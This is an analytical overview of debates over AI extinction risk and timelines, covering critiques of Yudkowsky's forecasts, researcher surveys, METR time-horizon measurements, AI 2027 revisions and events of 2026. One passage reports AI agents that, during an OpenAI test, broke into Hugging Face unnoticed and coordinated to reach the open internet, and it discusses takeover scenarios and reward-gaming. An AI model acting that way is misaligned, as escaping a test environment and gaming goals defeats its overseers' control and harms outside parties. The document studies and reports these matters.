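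Two of Garfinkel's examples were predictions that had clearly failed: Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast of extinction by nanotechnology, and his institute's guess that it would build superhuman AI by about 2010. Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology forecast was especially relevant because it closely resembled the new one. In both, Yudkowsky was far more confident than almost anyone else that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

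The other examples were harder to judge. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team transforming the world with little computing power. That looks much less plausible after a decade in which AI advanced through enormous training runs. He also treated the early arguments for AI risk as almost decisive, although they relied on a sudden takeoff that many researchers no longer expected. He used a theorem about rational choice to argue that advanced AIs would behave as if they were maximising something. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that almost any behaviour maximises something, so the theorem alone predicts very little.

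Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, thought it unfair to use the 1999 forecast at all. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made it, and he disowns on his website everything he wrote before 2002. Habryka compared the forecast to a foolish school essay and said he could find worse in the past of any other leader in effective altruism. Garfinkel answered that, unlike most school essays, the forecast had led Yudkowsky to found an organisation and spend years trying to avert the disaster he predicted. He added that Yudkowsky had explained at length why he used to think AI would be benevolent, but not why he had been so wrong about nanotechnology.

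Habryka then pointed to a passage in the 2021 dialogue where Yudkowsky mocks his own forecast and says that in 1999 hardly anybody put probabilities on such things. This is a weak excuse, because he did so himself. *The Plan to Singularity* gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, and it didn't arrive.

Garfinkel had also picked his examples because they were bad, acknowledging in the essay that they were "cherry-picked" and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. A list of misses can't show how often someone is wrong, and anyone who publishes bold predictions for 25 years will have some. But it can still count against the claim, which Garfinkel kept hearing, that Yudkowsky's record was exceptionally good.

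Richard Ngo raised the most interesting objection. He thought people should defer to Yudkowsky about which ideas to take seriously, since he had understood the problem long before most others. For someone doing original work, Ngo wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, and suggested correcting for it instead of ignoring him. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of a claim and every other researcher gives it 10%. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and then give it, say, 30% of the weight:

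0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

That was twice what the other researchers believed, and Ngo doubted that a factor of two would change many decisions about which research to fund.

Shah replied that the exact probability sometimes matters a lot. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a pandemic that would have killed everyone first makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it makes a lasting difference in half of cases. A funder choosing between AI safety and pandemic prevention therefore needs to know which figure is closer to the truth.

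Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer, and that he should have explained how he chose his examples. He considered dropping the example about rational choice. He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions, and that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of how likely it is.

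Those two points hold despite the replies. Yudkowsky was young in 1999, so his nanotechnology forecast counts for less, but he has made few other predictions of extinction by a particular date that anyone can now check. None of this is evidence that AI is safe. Christiano's and Carlsmith's arguments don't depend on Yudkowsky's predictions, and anyone able to assess those arguments directly should rely on them more than on his record. Everyone else has good reason to accept his view that the danger is serious, because many other researchers share it. They have much less reason to accept that disaster is almost certain, because most of the safety researchers who answered Bensinger's survey didn't think so.

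## Timelines and risk estimates since ChatGPT (2023–2026)

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some people who had spent their careers building neural networks, including two of the most respected, came to share the fears of the safety researchers in Bensinger's survey.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose group won the ImageNet contest in 2012, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further, and that he no longer thought so. A few days later he put it at 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. Part of his reason was that thousands of copies of a neural network can each learn from different data and then combine their weights, while people can only pass on what they know by talking or writing.

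Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, also shortened his timeline. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that researchers had expected AI in "decades or centuries" but that it might take only a few years. He gave American senators a similar estimate in July 2023. LeCun, who knew the technology equally well, thought the fears were absurd.

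Hinton and Bengio described their earlier timelines only after abandoning them. Their recollections are believable because AI researchers surveyed in 2022 also expected human-level AI to be decades away.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Bengio signed it but Hinton didn't, and no company paused. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in Time that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

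That May, Hinton and Bengio both signed a much shorter statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. The statement contained no probability or date, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it.

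### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace has led all four rounds of the AI Impacts survey, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. The questions have hardly changed, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations | Median chance of extinction or similar |
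|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The "all tasks" date is when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the full wording. Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and consider what is feasible, not what people would adopt. Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve, and AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each set and averaged the curves. By 2023, the average curve gave a 10% chance that such machines would be feasible by 2027.

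The "all occupations" dates look too late to be consistent with these. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In the latest round it was 56 years later. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the two questions went to different people, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual contradicted themselves. But the two groups should have given similar answers if they had understood the questions in the same way.

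The order of the questions may partly explain the gap. People in the occupations group first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and then for a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had a hard case in mind when they came to "all occupations". The word "task" may also suggest something short and well defined, while "occupation" may suggest everything a nurse or a judge does in a year. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest round, says that Grace's team doesn't know why the gap is so large.

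Anyone who quotes only 2042 is therefore choosing the earlier of two answers. The direction of change is more reliable, since both dates have moved much earlier since 2022. Korzekwa and colleagues at AI Impacts found that between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations.

The last column of the table mixes two questions. In 2016 AI Impacts asked how likely the long-run effect was to be "extremely bad", with extinction as an example. Later rounds also asked directly for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) quotes this second wording. Some respondents may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment.

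The average answer to the direct question rose from about 16% in 2023 to 18% in 2024. The median doubled, but this exaggerates the change. People tend to give round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few answers change.

The December 2024 survey round went to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% answered. Grace's team thinks it under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it draws on. The results appeared in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. The earlier rounds recruited from two conferences and the later ones from six publication venues, so changes in who answered may explain part of the shift to earlier forecast dates.

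Researchers who take extinction risk seriously don't necessarily consider it their main concern. Portfolio also describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents were seriously worried about AI making false information easier to spread, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

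### Measuring AI in human hours

Surveys record opinions, and forecasters wanted a measurement they could extend into the future. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, supplied one in March 2025. Its researchers collected several kinds of computer task, mostly in software, and timed skilled people doing them. They then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. The curve METR fits has roughly this form:

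chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^*b*)

*b* describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably replace an hour of someone's work.

Ordinary benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, but a scale based on how long tasks take people can cover many years of progress. In METR's January 2026 table, the time horizon is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but about every three months since 2024, though later estimates put the recent doubling time at about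 four months.

The doubling time greatly affects a forecast. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, which is about four years if each doubling takes seven months, and two years and four months if each takes four months.

METR can no longer check which is right, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In spring 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had built their forecasts on this measure, and their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes two further problems. Nobody knows what horizon a system would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up, which can move the forecast by years.

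Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes the more basic argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark tasks are tidier than most real work, because a computer has to be able to mark each one as a success or a failure. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which models handle much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which an American company automates programming in early 2027, then automates AI research, and has a superintelligence by the end of the year.

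The title *AI 2027* caused lasting confusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. His co-authors had later medians. He kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year. A person who gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029 has a most likely year of 2027 but a median of 2029, because the running total first passes 50% in that year.

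In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced its old model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Several newspapers reported the change as a dramatic retreat. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the forecasters complained that journalists had made a gradual change look sudden by comparing the group's earlier most likely year with its new median.

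Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, his main co-forecaster, graded the scenario in February 2026. They judged that most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule, but that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. If the whole scenario ran at that speed, superintelligence would arrive around mid-2029. They had some discretion in grading their own work, especially the qualitative predictions, but the result was unfavorable to their forecast.

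The forecasts then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point where an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The medians moved slightly earlier still in August, by which time the forecasters had begun to use estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, alongside METR's time horizon.

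AI Futures Project presented its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040; it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

### Later dates, and reasons for them

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting political questions. In June 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a much harder test than automating software.

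The dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

Some of the panel's numbers aren't probabilities. In one question, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI had followed the "rapid" scenario. An expert could give this answer if they were certain that the panel would split 23 to 77, or if they saw a 23% chance that all of them would say so. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

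The forecasting site Metaculus has earlier dates, though one has moved later. In 2023 its median for the first "weakly general" AI was about 2026 or 2027, and in July 2026 it was August 2028. This date probably depends as much on the question's criteria as on progress in AI, because one system has to pass a Turing test, solve Winograd schemas, do well on a school mathematics exam and explore *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice. Companies have little reason to build one system to pass all of these tests. The median for a more demanding question about general AI was October 2032, and it has stayed in the early 2030s since 2023.

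In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a general case for slow change. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and people changing how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades because owners had to redesign their buildings around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar speed, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that intelligence alone gives a machine power, and they expect people with good tools to stay in control.

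Their argument is convincing for hospitals and courts, but less so for AI companies, which can use a new model the day they finish it without needing anyone's permission. If AI speeds up AI research enough, very capable systems could exist before most of the economy has adopted the previous ones.

Robin Hanson's doubts also rest on data from across the economy. He and Keller Scholl studied expert ratings from 1999 to 2019 of how automated 832 kinds of American job were. They reported in 2020 that the features that made a job easy to automate had hardly changed, so they saw no sign of an automation revolution. The data don't cover the years since ChatGPT's release.

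So far, recent progress has been closer to what people with shorter timelines expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters had predicted much too little progress, AI experts somewhat too little, and company leaders slightly too much. He had also predicted too little himself. But forecasters who underestimated 18 months of benchmark scores could still be right about 2050 if progress slows later, for example because companies run short of money or computing power.

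### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its conclusion. They repeat the main arguments of *AGI Ruin* for a general audience, and use evolution to show how training could leave an AI with goals nobody intended. People evolved a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, but later invented sweeteners that provide none.

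Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligent AI. It would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares calls everyone's death "the most likely outcome".

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose had already answered much of this optimistically in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). Evolution could only select whole animals, they argue, while developers can see and change every connection in a network and test it in as many situations as they like. They put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. Their comparison with evolution is good and weakens the story about sweeteners. But developers can see every number in a network without understanding it, and training can only correct bad behaviour that somebody notices.

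The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, objected to the book for a different reason. He thinks a system's goals can be imperfect without being lethal. Like Christiano in 2022, he also expects people to learn from failures in weaker systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a stronger system to behave differently once it is able to defeat humans.

Other critics find the route to extinction too vague. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Scripps News that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, said that designing a virus is much easier than making one, because one mistake in the sequence or temperature usually ruins the result. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answered that a clever AI could trick laboratory workers into doing the experiments.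 The difficulty Xing describes makes a sudden, secret attack less likely, but it offers little protection if people have already spent years handing laboratories and factories over to AI systems.

### Bostrom's risky operation

In 2014, Nick Bostrom thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would still not exist in 2100. By 2025, he said he could no longer rule out superintelligence within a year or two, but he didn't conclude that people should stop developing it. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building it to a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal illness, since everyone now alive will eventually die anyway.

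He starts with a simple calculation. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligent medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it increases the average person's remaining life if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *p* below about 97%. This compares building it now with never building it. Waiting a year is a better alternative, because safety research might reduce the risk. If *m* is the chance that a person dies during that year and *d* is the reduction in risk, waiting is worthwhile when

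*d* > *m* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

If *m* is 0.8%, roughly the world's death rate, and *p* is 20%, the risk has to fall by at least 0.65 percentage points a year. Bostrom concludes that in many cases people should move quickly until they have a very capable system, then pause briefly to make it safe before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The answer depends on counting only people who are already alive, which Bostrom says he is doing for the sake of argument. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live, and calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. People who care about future generations therefore have little reason to accept the 97%. His 2002 case for early superintelligence relied on a different premise, that nanotechnology was the greater danger.

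### The agents of 2026 and the calls to slow down

For most of the two years before summer 2026, people who expected disaster seemed to be losing the public argument, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. In late July OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Investigators later described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, and other companies admitted to similar incidents.

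Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) treats the attack as an example of models putting a good score ahead of what their designers wanted. The agents weren't trying to take over the world. The robot hand that only appeared to be holding an object was a much smaller case of the same behaviour. The attack is good evidence that training can produce such behaviour in capable systems and that companies may notice it late, but weaker evidence that a model would pursue a plan of its own for years.

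In September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Others then published estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three, with the conditions attached to them, and Hinton gave a fourth to BBC Newsnight.

| Person | Chance of human extinction from AI | Period | Condition |
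|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Ten years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | Ten years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Some of these four people may only have become willing to speak, rather than changed their minds, since Coxon said that colleagues had told him of their fears in private. In December 2024, Hinton had put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%, so by September 2026 he was allowing for about the same danger in a third of the time.

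On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, returned to the question I. J. Good had raised in 1965. Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic were among its co-authors.

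Views seem to have changed less among researchers outside the companies. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports on a poll of 103 of them in early October, in which nearly 40% wanted slower development and another 16% wanted a temporary pause. Just over 40% put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. In the much larger AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 51% had put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. These results don't show a rise in concern, and the samples and questions differ too much to show a fall.

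### November 2026

The largest change in timelines came from a single report. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. On Anthropic's version of a broad index of benchmark scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the increase. The part due to AI is then

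1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

so AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced new dates. The milestone since August has been a "superhuman AI researcher", the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human researchers and have no AI.

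| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

They assume nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, and want an industry-wide pause.

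Lifland and his colleagues used several methods, and most gave dates in 2027. In one, they ran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. However, these futures had a very low probability in the model, so the model itself may be wrong, and filtering its results can't fix that. The group looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. The other methods are less independent than they look, since several rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's ratings of its own work.

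Outsiders can't check most of the evidence either, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said that publishing the redacted material would help competitors go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but thought it was "hard to say exactly how much".

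In the published figures, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the pace of progress had not quite doubled. Either they overestimated the gain, or something else, such as computing power, was limiting research. Hanson had predicted such a limit in 1998. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but its analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

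OpenAI published richer data later in the month and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure, Mother Jones reports. Naam adds that the length of real work tasks OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. If AI were bound to accelerate research this much, OpenAI, with comparable models, should have seen a larger increase, though Anthropic may be ahead.

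Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought both the surprise and some of the new dates were excessive. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he wrote that the companies had been describing this acceleration for months and that people should have believed them sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warned against plans that work only if it arrives that year.

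Paul Christiano's change was larger than Lifland's. In October 2023 he gave a 15% chance that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy, would exist by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. In an interview released on 16 November 2026, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, as HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* reports. The milestones differ, but both are far beyond human ability. He cited METR's estimate and the hundreds of mathematical results that new models had produced in about a month. Christiano, who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September and was speaking for himself, asked companies to pause work on more capable systems until they could make them safe.

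Shane Legg, who had kept nearly the same date for more than fifteen years, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November, according to Inc. Russia. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and whose median in 2022 was 2040, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also asked for much more and better evidence. Cotra and Christiano are married, and Mother Jones describes the whole circle as a small world, so agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Most people in that circle still thought the worst dangers were a few years away, not a few months. In early December, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Amodei published a second essay on slowing down, this time setting out what he wanted in legislation.
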